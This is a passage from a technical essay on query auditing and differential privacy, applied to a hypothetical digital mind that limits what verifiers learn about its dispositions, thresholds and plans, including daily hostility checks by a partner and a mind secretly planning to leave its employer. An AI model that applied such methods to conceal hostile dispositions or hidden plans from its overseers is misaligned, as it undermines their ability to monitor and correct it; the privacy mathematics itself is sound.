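The auditors so far guard against full compromise, in which the questioner can work out a private value exactly. This definition is too weak because it allows a questioner to become 99.9 percent sure of a value. It is also too strict for yes-or-no data. The number of yeses in any group could turn out to be zero or the size of the group, and either would reveal every member's value. A simulatable auditor that guarded against full compromise would therefore refuse to count any group of the example mind's dispositions. This includes a group of 200, even though the chance that all 200 match is 2⁻¹⁹⁹ if each disposition is equally likely to be yes or no.

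Kenthapadi and colleagues' probabilistic definition deals with both problems. It divides the range of each private value into bands and, for each band, compares the probabilities before and after the answers that the value lies in it. Their ratio must stay between 1 − λ and 1/(1 − λ), where λ is a tolerance set in advance. Over a fixed number of questions, the auditor must keep the chance that an attacker ever pushes a ratio outside these bounds below a second limit, δ.

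Suppose λ is 0.2 and a verifier starts out thinking each disposition is equally likely to be yes or no. Its belief about any one of them must then stay between 40 and 60 percent. If the mind proves exactly how many of 200 dispositions are yes, the belief about each becomes that number divided by 200, so the rule holds if the count is from 80 to 120. The count falls outside that range about 0.4 percent of the time, so if δ is 1 percent, the auditor can approve this as a first question. For a group of 20, the count has to be from 8 to 12. It falls outside that range 26 percent of the time, so the auditor refuses.

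The auditor can decide whether to refuse a question by simulation. It generates many sets of data that fit the answers so far, computes the new answer from each set, and refuses if too many of those answers would break the rule. Kenthapadi and colleagues developed such an auditor for sums of real numbers drawn from a known distribution. The guarantee fails if the data come from a different distribution or if the questioner knows more than the auditor assumes. Even when the assumptions hold, a mind may occasionally, by chance, prove a count that exposes something.

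### Yes-or-no answers are hard to audit

Yes-or-no dispositions cause a further difficulty, even for an offline auditor. Suppose a mind proves three facts about four dispositions, A, B, C and D: exactly one of A, B and C is yes, exactly one of B and D is yes, and exactly one of A and D is yes. A and B each differ from D, so they must match. They can't both be yes, because only one of A, B and C is. So A and B are no, and C and D are yes. Together the three proofs reveal all four dispositions, though none reveals any on its own. If the values could be any real numbers, many would fit the same sums (A + B + C = 1, B + D = 1 and A + D = 1), such as 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7.

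Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, showed that auditing such data is NP-hard in general, so every known general method can take time that grows exponentially with the amount of data. The problem remains NP-hard when each question covers a range in two dimensions, such as an age band and an income band. They give an exact and efficient method for the case where each question covers a range on a single scale. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) later identified every class of statistical question about data with finitely many values that an auditor can check in polynomial time. If a plausible conjecture holds, all the others are as hard as the hardest problems of their kind.

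A mind could use the easy case by arranging its dispositions along one scale, such as how much is at stake, and counting only over unbroken stretches of it. It would then know exactly which sets of answers expose a disposition. But it couldn't answer a partner's question specifically about promises to friends if the dispositions involved were scattered along the scale.

Kleinberg and colleagues also offer a quick test, which Shmatikov's slides explain. It groups together dispositions that are included in exactly the same questions. If every group contains at least one yes and one no, the answers can't reveal any single disposition, because swapping a yes with a no in the same group would leave every answer unchanged. The test never approves a set of answers that would reveal a disposition, but it may reject safe ones.

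If the mind uses this shortcut to decide whether to answer each question as it arrives, however, the shortcut has the same flaw as the earlier auditors, because the decision to refuse depends on the true values. If a verifier asks a mind how many of two dispositions it has, the mind answers "one" if it has exactly one and refuses if it has both or neither. A refusal therefore shows that the two values match, and a later answer about either disposition would reveal both.

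More encouragingly, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor of sums refuses few questions when the database is large. A small number of sums over many unknowns rarely isolates one of them. They also developed efficient auditors for maximums and for mixtures of maximums and minimums.

A low refusal rate is not a sign of safety if the auditor treats yes-or-no data as real numbers. About 1,500 well-chosen exact counts can determine all 10,000 of the example mind's yes-or-no dispositions, but if the dispositions could take any real value, the same counts would leave most of them undetermined. An auditor that allowed for any real value could therefore approve most or all of the counts while the verifier reconstructed every disposition. The mind would need an auditor that accounts for the yes-or-no values, which is the hard case, or one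 that refuses much more often.

### Tracking what the verifier believes

A different kind of auditor keeps a running estimate of what each questioner believes. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, call the rules it enforces knowledge-based policies. The owner sets a limit t on how likely a questioner may be to guess a secret. Before answering, the auditor works out how the questioner's beliefs would change after each possible answer. It answers only if

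P(s | o) ≤ t for every possible answer o and every possible value s of the secret.

The condition doesn't depend on the true value, so a refusal reveals nothing about it. The owner can set different limits for different secrets, such as a 1 in 5 chance of guessing a birthday but only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the combination of birth date, postcode and gender.

In Mardziel and colleagues' main example, Bob wants no advertiser to have more than a 20 percent chance of guessing his birthday. An advertiser asks whether it falls between day 260 and day 266 of the year. A yes would leave seven possible days, each with about a 14 percent chance, so the auditor answers, and the answer is no. The next day the advertiser asks about days 261 to 267. A yes would now reveal that Bob's birthday is day 267, because the earlier answer ruled out the other six days. The auditor refuses to answer, and it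 would refuse whether or not Bob was born on day 267.

The auditor can also approve more questions if it keeps track of the actual answers. Suppose that after the first no, the advertiser had asked about days 265 to 271. A yes would leave five possible days, each with a chance of exactly 20 percent, so the auditor could answer. If it had judged both questions in advance, it would have refused the pair, because two yeses would leave only days 265 and 266.

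The auditor has to judge each question by its most revealing possible answer. If it approved questions by their average effect and then withheld the occasional revealing answer, the refusal would again reveal the secret. The first birthday question could be approved this way, because on average it raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1 in 365 to 2 in 365.

The same policy can protect the example mind's threshold. If the limit is 1 in 16 and the verifier considers all 1,024 levels equally likely, at least 16 levels must remain possible after any answer. The table shows how the auditor would treat four possible opening questions.

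| Question about the threshold | Levels left after yes | Levels left after no | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it above 512? | 512 | 512 | Answer |
| Is it above 1,000? | 24 | 1,000 | Answer |
| Is it above 1,010? | 14 | 1,010 | Refuse |
| Is it exactly 700? | 1 | 1,023 | Refuse |

A verifier using binary search narrows the threshold to 16 possible levels after six answers, and the auditor refuses the seventh question. The verifier therefore learns six bits instead of the ten that a full search would give. This protection may still be too weak, because a threat at the top of the remaining range would exceed the threshold by at most 15 levels. The mind would do better to limit how confident the verifier can be that the threshold lies in any narrow range.

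*Synthesis of Probabilistic Privacy Enforcement* proposes changing a question that breaks the policy instead of refusing it. If asked whether its threshold is above 1,010, the mind might offer to prove whether the threshold is above 1,000. A partner who wants reassurance about large threats would probably find this nearly as useful. The auditor must choose the replacement without looking at the threshold, or the choice will reveal something about it.

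### What if the auditor is wrong about the verifier?

Knowledge-based policies depend on what the auditor assumes the verifier believes at the start. Suppose the firm that built the mind uses only two thresholds, 300 and 700, and the verifier knows this but the auditor doesn't. The auditor assumes that all 1,024 possible thresholds are equally likely and approves the question "Is the threshold above 512?" The answer tells the verifier the exact threshold, while the auditor's records still list 512 candidates.

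The auditor can allow for some error about what the verifier believes by considering a set of possible beliefs. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a set of slides on the method by Mardziel, Magill and their colleagues, gives the example of someone whose age is between 30 and 60, with no age more than twice as likely as another. If the same is true of levels, the likeliest of n remaining levels has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). To keep that probability within 1 in 16, the mind must leave at least 31 levels possible, so the binary search gets five answers instead of six. That is only one fewer, but this set of beliefs doesn't include those of a verifier who knows about the two factory settings. If the auditor allowed for verifiers who might already know almost anything, it would have to refuse every question.

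Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to answers, does not require modeling a questioner's beliefs and protects against a much wider range of questioners. Mardziel and colleagues object that the noise makes questions about one person almost useless. At a commonly recommended setting, the yes-or-no birthday answer would be correct only about 52 percent of the time. Their own method gives exact answers and has no preset limit on the number of questions, as long as its assumptions about the questioner are right. It also keeps a separate estimate for each questioner, so questioners who share their answers can know more than any single estimate shows.

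Calculating what a questioner believes is difficult too. Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* that approximate methods can underestimate what an adversary knows, while exact ones are impractical for large problems. Mardziel and colleagues represent beliefs as regions of possible values with upper and lower limits on their probabilities. A single question about whether Bob's age is a multiple of ten can split two regions into as many as 18. Their program merges regions to save time but never understates the questioner's chance of guessing correctly, so any error leads to an unnecessary refusal rather than a leak.

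Their program handles questions that put simple linear conditions on whole numbers, and it takes from milliseconds to seconds on the birthday examples. *ANOSY* (2022) adds machine-checked proofs that the auditor's estimate of the questioner's knowledge is correct, and in tests it handled several questions in a row without losing precision. Neither system comes close to auditing a program that reads a whole mind to decide whether it is trustworthy, because the auditor would have to work out which of an enormous number of possible minds would pass.

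### When no proof arrives

Unlike a database, which can answer yes or no, a zero-knowledge proof can only establish that a statement is true. If a mind doesn't provide a requested proof that its threshold is above 640, the verifier will suspect that the statement is false. If the mind proves every such statement that is true, silence is as informative as a proof of the opposite. An extortionist could therefore find the threshold by binary search even if the mind never admitted to any weakness.

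If a mind ignores some requests at random, a verifier can infer less from its silence, but still something. Suppose the verifier thinks a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the mind ignores half of all requests at random and otherwise proves the statement if it is true. Silence then lowers the probability that the statement is true from one half to one third, and the verifier learns an average of 0.31 bits from each request.

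The mind can avoid this by having an auditor decide whether to allow the question, using only the public record and not the mind's state. If the auditor allows it, the mind proves whichever answer is true, either that the threshold is above 640 or that it is not. If the auditor refuses, the mind doesn't attempt a proof. A person can hardly forget a secret while deciding whether to discuss it, but a digital mind could leave that decision to a separate program that sees only the list of earlier proofs.

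Every other kind of non-answer needs the same treatment as a refusal. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design in which an AI auditor inspects private data on a verifier's behalf, allows four outputs: true, false, unsure and error. Each response can therefore carry up to two bits, twice as much as a plain yes or no. If "unsure" is more likely for some secrets than for others, it leaks information about the secret, as does an error that occurs only when the data have a certain property.

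The mind also has to follow the auditor's decisions when they are inconvenient. A verifier can run a simulatable auditor's public program itself and see that it allows a question. If the mind then refuses to answer because the truth is embarrassing, the verifier will know that the auditor didn't cause the refusal. A mind that wants its refusals to reveal nothing must therefore commit to proving the answer to every question its auditor allows, including the ones that show where it would give in.

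## How does a differential privacy budget add up over many answers?

A mind can use differential privacy instead of refusing risky questions. Differential privacy adds randomness to the mind's answers so that no single protected item has much influence on what a verifier sees. The leakage from separate answers adds up by known rules, so the mind can set a total disclosure budget in advance and keep many answers within it.

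### One noisy answer

The definition compares neighbouring minds. Here these are two possible states of the example mind, x and x′, that differ in one disposition, such as whether it would report a friend. (Protecting something larger than one disposition would take more noise.) As Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it for databases, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

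P[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon limits how much more likely an output can be in one state than in the other. At ε = 0.01, the disposition changes the probability of any output by at most about 1 percent. Delta allows for rare exceptions, and many procedures don't need it.

Randomized response is the simplest such procedure for one yes-or-no fact. The mind gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, a mind that would report a friend answers yes 75 percent of the time, and a mind that wouldn't answers yes 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is three, which is e^ε. If ε is 0.01, the answer is true only 50.25 percent of the time. With either setting, the mind can no longer prove the fact itself and would have to prove instead that it followed the procedure.

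The guarantee needs no assumption about the verifier because an answer multiplies the verifier's earlier odds by the ratio of that answer's probabilities in the two states. With ε = ln 3, that ratio is always between one third and three. After a yes, a verifier who was 50 percent sure that the mind would report a friend becomes 75 percent sure, one who was 90 percent sure becomes 96 percent sure, and one who was 1 percent sure becomes 3 percent sure. The limit holds even for a verifier who already knows the other 9,999 dispositions. However, differential privacy can't remove knowledge the verifier already has from the mind's template.

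### Adding up the answers

If the verifier repeats its question and the mind randomises afresh each time, the majority of 21 answers at ε = ln 3 is right 99.4 percent of the time. So a guarantee for one answer is of little use without a rule for how privacy loss adds up over many. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy.

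The privacy loss of an answer a is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities, ln(P[a | x] / P[a | x′]). If δ is 0, the loss always lies between −ε and ε. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, so the ratios multiply:

P[a₁, …, aₖ | x] / P[a₁, …, aₖ | x′] ≤ e^ε₁ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ).

Under basic composition, the epsilons add up, and so do any deltas. This holds even when the verifier chooses each question based on earlier answers. The verifier can't see the mind's state, so given the same earlier answers, it would choose the same next question for either mind, and its choices cancel out of the ratio.

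By this rule, 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 add up to ε = 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a verifier who began at even odds could end up 99.995 percent sure. But with randomized response about a single disposition, the loss reaches 10 only if all 1,000 answers are true, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁹, or all are false, which is even less likely. Each answer raises or lowers the loss by 0.01, almost equally often, so most of the changes cancel.

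Advanced composition takes advantage of this. In the form that Rogers and colleagues quote, k answers at the same ε, each with no delta of its own, have a total cost of

k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)).

The first term accounts for the slight tendency of answers to be true, and the second for the chance that they reveal more than expected. For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, the terms are 0.10 and 1.66, for a total of 1.76. The same verifier could become at most about 85 percent sure, except in the rare cases that δ allows.

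The advanced formula gives a lower total when there are many small losses. At ε = 0.01, simple addition gives the lower total for up to about 28 answers. For the 21 answers at ε = ln 3, simple addition gives 23, while the advanced formula gives more than 70.

In the 1,000-answer example, δ allows a one in a million chance that the privacy loss exceeds 1.76. The loss can't exceed 10, because each answer has an ε of 0.01 and a δ of zero. In other procedures, δ can allow much worse failures. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) describes a procedure that reveals the secret completely with a probability of at most δ and otherwise returns a blank. It satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0. If each answer has a one in a million chance of revealing the secret, the chance that it is revealed is about 0.1 percent after a thousand answers and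 63 percent after a million.

Delta also has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of protected items. Suppose the example mind picked one of its 10,000 dispositions at random and published it. Each disposition would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, so the procedure would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it would expose a disposition every time.

### Choosing what to spend and when to stop

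The advanced calculation assumes that the number of answers and the epsilon of each are fixed before the first question. The verifier may choose its questions as it goes, but not how accurate the answers will be or when to stop. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* that an analyst who learns that one more calculation will be enough should be able to use the rest of the budget on it, and that one who is struggling should be able to stretch the budget over more calculations. A mind's partner might likewise want one accurate answer to settle a last doubt.

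The freedom to stop matters because a verifier who watches the answers can stop when they happen to have been unusually revealing. Similarly, a gambler who bets the same amount each round on a fair coin toss has a 46 percent chance of being ahead after exactly 100 rounds. If he can leave as soon as he is ahead, his chance of leaving ahead within those 100 rounds is 92 percent.

Rogers and colleagues show that basic composition still works when the verifier chooses everything as it goes, because the sum of the epsilons limits the loss in every possible series of answers. But the advanced formula does not always give a valid limit when applied to the epsilons actually used. They propose two replacements for it, each for a different use.

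A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget. Before each answer, it checks the epsilons and deltas of the previous answers and the proposed one, then either continues or halts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it halts before the loss exceeds the budget. Like a simulatable auditor, it uses only public information, so halting reveals nothing more about the dispositions. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget. After every answer, it reports an upper bound on the loss so far, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, all of these bounds hold.

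Bounding the loss is harder for an odometer than for a filter because the odometer's limit starts low and rises as answers accumulate, and the verifier can stop when the loss looks worst compared with that limit. Rogers and colleagues prove that this makes a penalty unavoidable. In their proof, the verifier gets on the order of log n nearly independent chances over n answers to catch the loss above the limit. To keep the overall risk at δ, the odometer must in effect divide δ by log n. A filter avoids this penalty because it only has to keep the loss below one fixed level.

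The unavoidable increase is usually small. If n is 10,000 and δ is one in a million, it raises the main term by about 8 percent. Rogers and colleagues' methods add more because their constants are large. The table gives the total epsilon for the 1,000 answers, again with a δ of one in a million.

| Method | Total epsilon |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 |
| Advanced composition, everything fixed in advance | 1.76 |
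| Rogers and colleagues' filter | 2.63 |
| Rogers and colleagues' odometer, for 10,000 dispositions | 3.37 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues' filter | 1.71 |

Whitehouse and colleagues removed the filter's extra cost by measuring progress with the sum of the squared epsilons instead of the number of answers. By this measure, one answer at ε = 0.1 uses as much as 100 answers at 0.01. Their filter continues as long as

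√(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + ½ × Σεᵢ²

stays within the budget. The result is slightly below 1.76 only because the older formula has a looser first term. A sharper version of advanced composition also gives 1.71, so in this example the freedom to choose each epsilon costs nothing. Whitehouse and colleagues' odometers can match advanced composition at one moment chosen in advance, or come close to it at every moment.

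### Counting the loss more exactly

An epsilon records only the worst loss an answer could cause. An exact account keeps every possible loss and its probability, and computers can combine these distributions quickly. But a filter that adds up the distributions and halts when the total no longer fits the budget can fail, as *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) independently prove.

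The problem arises when the verifier can choose between two follow-up questions and neither is more revealing in every respect. One might reveal a little every time, while the other usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals a lot. The filter checks that the first answer fits the budget together with either follow-up. But a verifier who sees the first answer before choosing can pick whichever follow-up is then more useful, and this strategy can exceed the budget even though each pair of questions stays within it. Tran and colleagues found such failures with a form of noise widely used in training machine learning models.

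Regehr and colleagues prove that the damage is limited. For a common class of questions, the true epsilon and delta exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of answers. They also offer a safe alternative that tracks the remaining budget instead of the budget spent. For many small losses and a large budget, it allows about 57 percent more answers than an earlier filter of the same kind, and no method could allow more even if the epsilons were fixed in advance. If a mind used only Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the exact filter would be valid without correction.

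Another way to save budget is to count the loss that the answers actually caused. In 2025, Pan proposed a filter that does this, and Taylor and colleagues describe and build on it. Before each answer, the filter checks every possible output and refuses to answer if any of them would push the actual loss above the budget.

Suppose the mind has a budget of 1 and answers repeated questions about one disposition using randomized response at ε = 0.01. Basic composition allows 100 answers. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter allows about 350, with a δ of one in a million. Pan's filter allows answers until the numbers of yeses and noes differ by 100, which takes about 9,200 answers on average. The verifier's odds still can't change by more than a factor of e (about 2.7), because most of the answers cancel out.

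When δ isn't zero, one natural rule for this kind of filter fails. The rule permits an answer if it has at most a δ chance of pushing the loss over the budget. Taylor and colleagues apply it to the procedure that usually returns a blank but occasionally reveals everything. The actual loss is still zero after every blank, so the rule keeps permitting attempts until the secret comes out. Their own filter divides δ over a limited number of answers. It also decides whether to accept another question before it reads the current answer, so when it stops doesn't depend on that answer.

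Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, prove that a filter that sees the answers can allow arbitrarily many more of them than one that doesn't. In their example, each answer has a small probability θ of causing any loss. A filter that sees the answers can wait for the first loss, which takes about 1/θ answers, while one that doesn't must account for the possibility that a loss has already happened. Letting the filter make random decisions can bring equally large gains. But these cases are specially constructed, and they don't show how large the gain would be for an ordinary series of questions.

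### A daily check for a warning sign

Some questions matter only if the answer is alarming. Suppose a partner wants to know each day whether the example mind has become dangerous. A program counts how many of the mind's 10,000 dispositions are hostile in the situations it might meet that day, and the partner wants a warning if the count passes 500. If the mind changes from day to day, neighbouring minds are two histories of the mind that differ in the same single disposition every day, so their counts on any day differ by at most one.

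The sparse vector technique is a way to report on such a series cheaply. It uses Laplace noise, which is symmetric around zero and has a scale b, where each further distance b from zero makes a value e times less likely. Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, give the basic algorithm:

1. Before the first day, the mind adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and keeps the result secret.
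2. Each day, it adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, it reports "below" and continues the next day.
4. Otherwise it reports "above" and stops.

The whole series uses ε of the privacy budget, however many days it lasts. The argument compares two neighbouring minds that produce the same reports. On any day, the second mind's count could be one higher than the first's. If its noisy threshold is also one higher, every "below" report stays the same. Raising the threshold noise by one uses ε/2 of the budget, and this single change covers every day before the crossing. On the day of the crossing, the second mind's count could instead be one lower, so the noise added to that count must be two higher to pass the raised threshold. With noise of scale 4/ε, that uses the other ε/2.

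*Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives the accuracy of this method over k days. With probability 1 − β, no report is wrong by more than (8/ε) × ln(2k/β). For a year of checks at ε = 1 with a 99 percent chance of success, the margin is about 90. A "below" report then means the count is at most 590, and a warning means it is at least 410. Ten years of checks would widen the margin only to about 108.

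If the mind instead published a noisy count every day for a year within the same total budget, the margin would be about 3,800 under basic composition, or about 1,100 under Whitehouse and colleagues' filter with a δ of one in a million. Both margins would be too large to be useful for a threshold of 500.

When the technique is used as an alarm, a count that stays just below 500 will probably set it off by chance before long, and the mind will then have used up its ε. The warning doesn't include the count, so measuring it uses more of the privacy budget. Each restart after a warning uses another ε. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) describes a version that continues until it has given c warnings, but the noise on each count grows in proportion to c.

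Kaplan and colleagues found a way to continue after a warning without starting again. Their algorithm removes each item from later counts once it has contributed to a set number of warnings, so the privacy loss depends on how often any one item contributes rather than on the total number of warnings. This works well when different people in a database cause different warnings. In a mind, the same hostile dispositions might cause all of them, and the algorithm would eventually stop counting the dispositions that worried the partner.

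Small changes to the technique can also break its privacy guarantee. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, found that most published variants were not private. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) describes the correct version's proof as notoriously tricky to write by hand and presents a program that verifies it. A mind should therefore require a machine-checked proof of the exact version it runs.

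### When the budget runs out

Software can enforce a budget automatically. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that includes both filters and odometers. In one example, a program with a budget of ε = 1 requests the number of rows in a table twice, and each request uses 1. The program prints the first noisy answer, and the filter stops it before the second.

Such a stop is safe but inconvenient for a mind, because the mind can no longer reassure a new partner with even a harmless fact if that fact depends on the protected dispositions.

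The mind can still reuse old answers. Differential privacy has a property called post-processing immunity, which means that no calculation on a published answer can weaken its privacy guarantee unless the calculation uses the secret again. The mind can repeat a stored answer or add two noisy counts together without using more of its privacy budget. If it had stored its first answer at ε = ln 3 and repeated it 21 times, the verifier would still have an answer that is right 75 percent of the time. But stored answers go out of date if the mind changes, and they may not cover what a new partner wants to know.

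The mind could also exceed its budget. Basic composition would still give a valid total, but one more answer at ε = ln 3 would triple the largest possible change in a verifier's odds. The mind couldn't withdraw earlier answers to compensate. An odometer would show the higher total, but by then the answer would be public. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, note that odometers can provide guarantees after the fact but not in advance.

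Räisä and colleagues study systems that choose their epsilon after seeing results, for example by reducing the noise until an answer is accurate enough. They point out that the chosen epsilon can itself reveal private information. Similarly, a mind that exceeded its budget only when the true answer was flattering would reveal that the answer was flattering by exceeding it. Räisä and colleagues also prove that one existing definition for such systems lacks post-processing immunity, and they propose another that has it.

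If the mind can raise its budget, a verifier also has a reason to press it to do so, for instance by refusing to sign an agreement without another answer. *DDUO* wouldn't prevent this, since Abuah and colleagues designed it for programmers who make honest mistakes, and a malicious programmer can bypass it. To resist such pressure, the mind would need a filter that it couldn't switch off.

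## Can an answer convince the verifier and still protect the mind?

A mind that keeps within a strict privacy budget may convince nobody. The limit that differential privacy puts on changes in a verifier's beliefs applies to an honest partner as much as to an extortionist. If the total loss on a fact is ε, with no δ for exceptions, then

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

Suppose a partner thinks it equally likely that the mind will keep an agreement or break it. At ε = 1, the partner can become at most 73 percent sure that the mind will keep it. Confidence of 99.9 percent means odds of 999 to 1, which requires an ε of at least ln 999, or about 6.9, and a higher ε if the partner starts out suspicious.

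| Total ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Whether 73 percent confidence is enough depends on the stakes. A partner who gains $100 if the mind keeps its word can accept a loss of up to about $270 if it doesn't. That confidence is far too low for an agreement that risks $50,000 to gain $100.

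A zero-knowledge proof of the fact itself far exceeds any such budget. If a mind that will break the agreement could fake the proof with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a valid proof multiplies the partner's odds that the mind will keep the agreement by about 2¹⁰⁰, an ε of about 69. So a convincing proof of a fact can't keep that fact private, although it can keep other facts private.

Adding noise to the verdict doesn't avoid this conflict. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes auditing AI agents for yes-or-no safety properties with zero-knowledge proofs and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. If an auditor adds this noise to a verdict of 0 or 1 at ε = 1 and rounds the result, the verdict is right only 70 percent of the time. Making it right 99.9 percent of the time would take an ε of about 12.4. The theoretical minimum is 6.9, but Laplace noise is not the most efficient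 choice for a single yes-or-no answer.

### The least a convincing test can reveal

The same conflict appears when leakage is measured as an average number of bits. For example, proofs of human authorship have a minimum leakage of about 0.81 bits per decision. The derivation assumes that the verifier starts at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty, and that the test accepts every human. If the test also accepts 5.8 percent of machines, its overall error rate is half that, or 2.9 percent. At that error rate, the verifier can have at most 0.19 bits of uncertainty left, so it must have learned at least 0.81.

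The general formula in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* is

minimum leakage = 1 − h((1 − β + α) / 2),

where α is the share of machines that the test accepts, β is the share of humans that it accepts, and h(p) is the number of bits in a yes-or-no fact that has probability p.

The figure of 0.81 depends on both assumptions. A verifier who already believes that 99 in 100 authors are human has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether an author is human, so no test can reveal more than that on average. The assumption that every human passes is generous. The test checks 12 features of a person's typing and accepts the middle 99.7 percent of people on each one. If the features were independent, about 3.5 percent of people would fail at least one check, and the minimum would fall to about 0.73 bits.

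A less reliable test can leak less. The paper reports that when forgers know all the checks and adapt to them, a single checkpoint wrongly rejects 32.9 percent of humans and wrongly accepts 32.9 percent of forgers. At that error rate, the minimum leakage is 0.09 bits, but a pass only doubles the verifier's odds that the author is human.

The bound counts only information about the fact being tested, and it is an average, so it can understate the leakage for an individual. With the first set of assumptions, a pass multiplies the odds that the author is human by 17, which corresponds to an ε of 2.8. But a failure proves that the author is a machine, because every human passes, and no finite ε covers that outcome.

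### Which minds should look alike?

The mind has to reveal some facts to convince anyone, so it must decide which others its privacy budget will protect, which it does by choosing which minds count as neighbours. *Kantorovich Mechanism for Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) compares three versions of this choice for secrets in general. Local differential privacy gives a guarantee for every pair of secrets, ordinary differential privacy for neighbouring pairs, and Pufferfish privacy for a list of named pairs.

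If the mind hides the difference between every pair of its possible states, a verifier can learn little about it. At ε = 1, a partner who is 50 percent confident in the statement "I will keep this agreement" can become at most 73 percent confident, and the same limit applies to any other statement. The number of hostile dispositions could be anything from 0 to 10,000, so hiding the difference between any two minds requires Laplace noise of scale 10,000, which is too much for even a rough count to be useful.

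The mind can say much more if neighbouring minds differ in only one memory or disposition. The count of hostile dispositions then changes by at most one between neighbours, so noise of scale 1 is enough for ε = 1. The mind can state that about 300 of its 10,000 dispositions are hostile, and that number will be within 7 of the true count 99.9 percent of the time.

This is consistent with the limit on persuasion because the partner is learning about many dispositions at once. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loss of ε for one entry becomes kε for a group of k entries. A mind with 300 hostile dispositions differs from one with 700 in at least 400 places, so even at ε = 0.04, a partner's odds between the two can change by a factor of up to e¹⁶, or about nine million. If the partner checks whether the noisy count is below 500, it tells these two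 minds apart 99.98 percent of the time. But its odds on any one disposition change by at most about 4 percent, provided the dispositions are independent.

With this choice, the mind still can't convince anyone that it would never report a friend, because that is a single disposition. It can't convincingly promise to keep an agreement either, if keeping it depends on only one or two dispositions.

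Pufferfish privacy lets the mind name the secrets that matter and speak more freely about the rest. It needs three things, which *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) lists as a set of possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that must be hard to tell apart, and a set of beliefs that an adversary might plausibly hold about the data. For every named pair s₁ and s₂, every such belief θ and every possible answer a, the rule is

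P[a | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × P[a | s₂, θ].

Here the probability comes from the verifier's uncertainty about the rest of the mind as well as any noise, so even an exact answer can satisfy the rule.

Suppose the mind names one pair, a capitulation threshold above 512 and one at or below it. Suppose also that 90 percent of minds with high thresholds would keep a certain agreement, compared with 80 percent of minds with low thresholds. A proof that the mind will keep the agreement multiplies the verifier's odds of a high threshold by 90/80, or 1.125. A proof that the mind will break it doubles the odds of a low threshold. Doubling the odds corresponds to ε = 0.69, so a mind with a budget of 1 can prove to its partner with certainty whether it will keep the agreement.

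The mind couldn't prove that it would keep the agreement even under a threat at level 700 without also revealing that its threshold is above 512, because no mind with a threshold of 512 or less could give that proof. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes the principle as revealing some features only to the extent that the sensitive data stays hidden.

### One intention in thousands of memories

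Protecting each memory separately works poorly when memories are connected. Suppose a mind secretly plans to leave its employer, and 2,000 of its memories contain traces of the plan. The employer asks how many memories concern leaving, and the mind adds noise with a scale of 100 to the count, which protects each memory with ε = 0.01. The reported count will be around 2,000 if the plan exists and around 0 if it doesn't, so the employer can tell whether the plan exists 99.998 percent of the time.

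The group rule gives the plan a loss of up to 2,000 × 0.01 = 20, which is too high to protect it. Reducing the loss to 1 would require ε = 0.0005 for each memory, and the noise would then have a scale of 2,000, as large as the signal. A mind that uses this method to show that few of its dispositions are hostile also exposes any private plan that affects enough of its memories.

A proof about one disposition also leaks information about other dispositions correlated with it. Suppose half of all minds would forgive a first offence, and 20 percent of those would report a friend, compared with 80 percent of the rest. Before any proof, the verifier puts the chance that a mind would report a friend at 50 percent. If the mind proves that it would forgive, that chance falls to 20 percent. The odds have fallen by a factor of four, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.4.

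Noise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the mind answers the question about forgiveness by randomized response at ε = 1, a yes lowers the verifier's belief about reporting from 50 to 36 percent.

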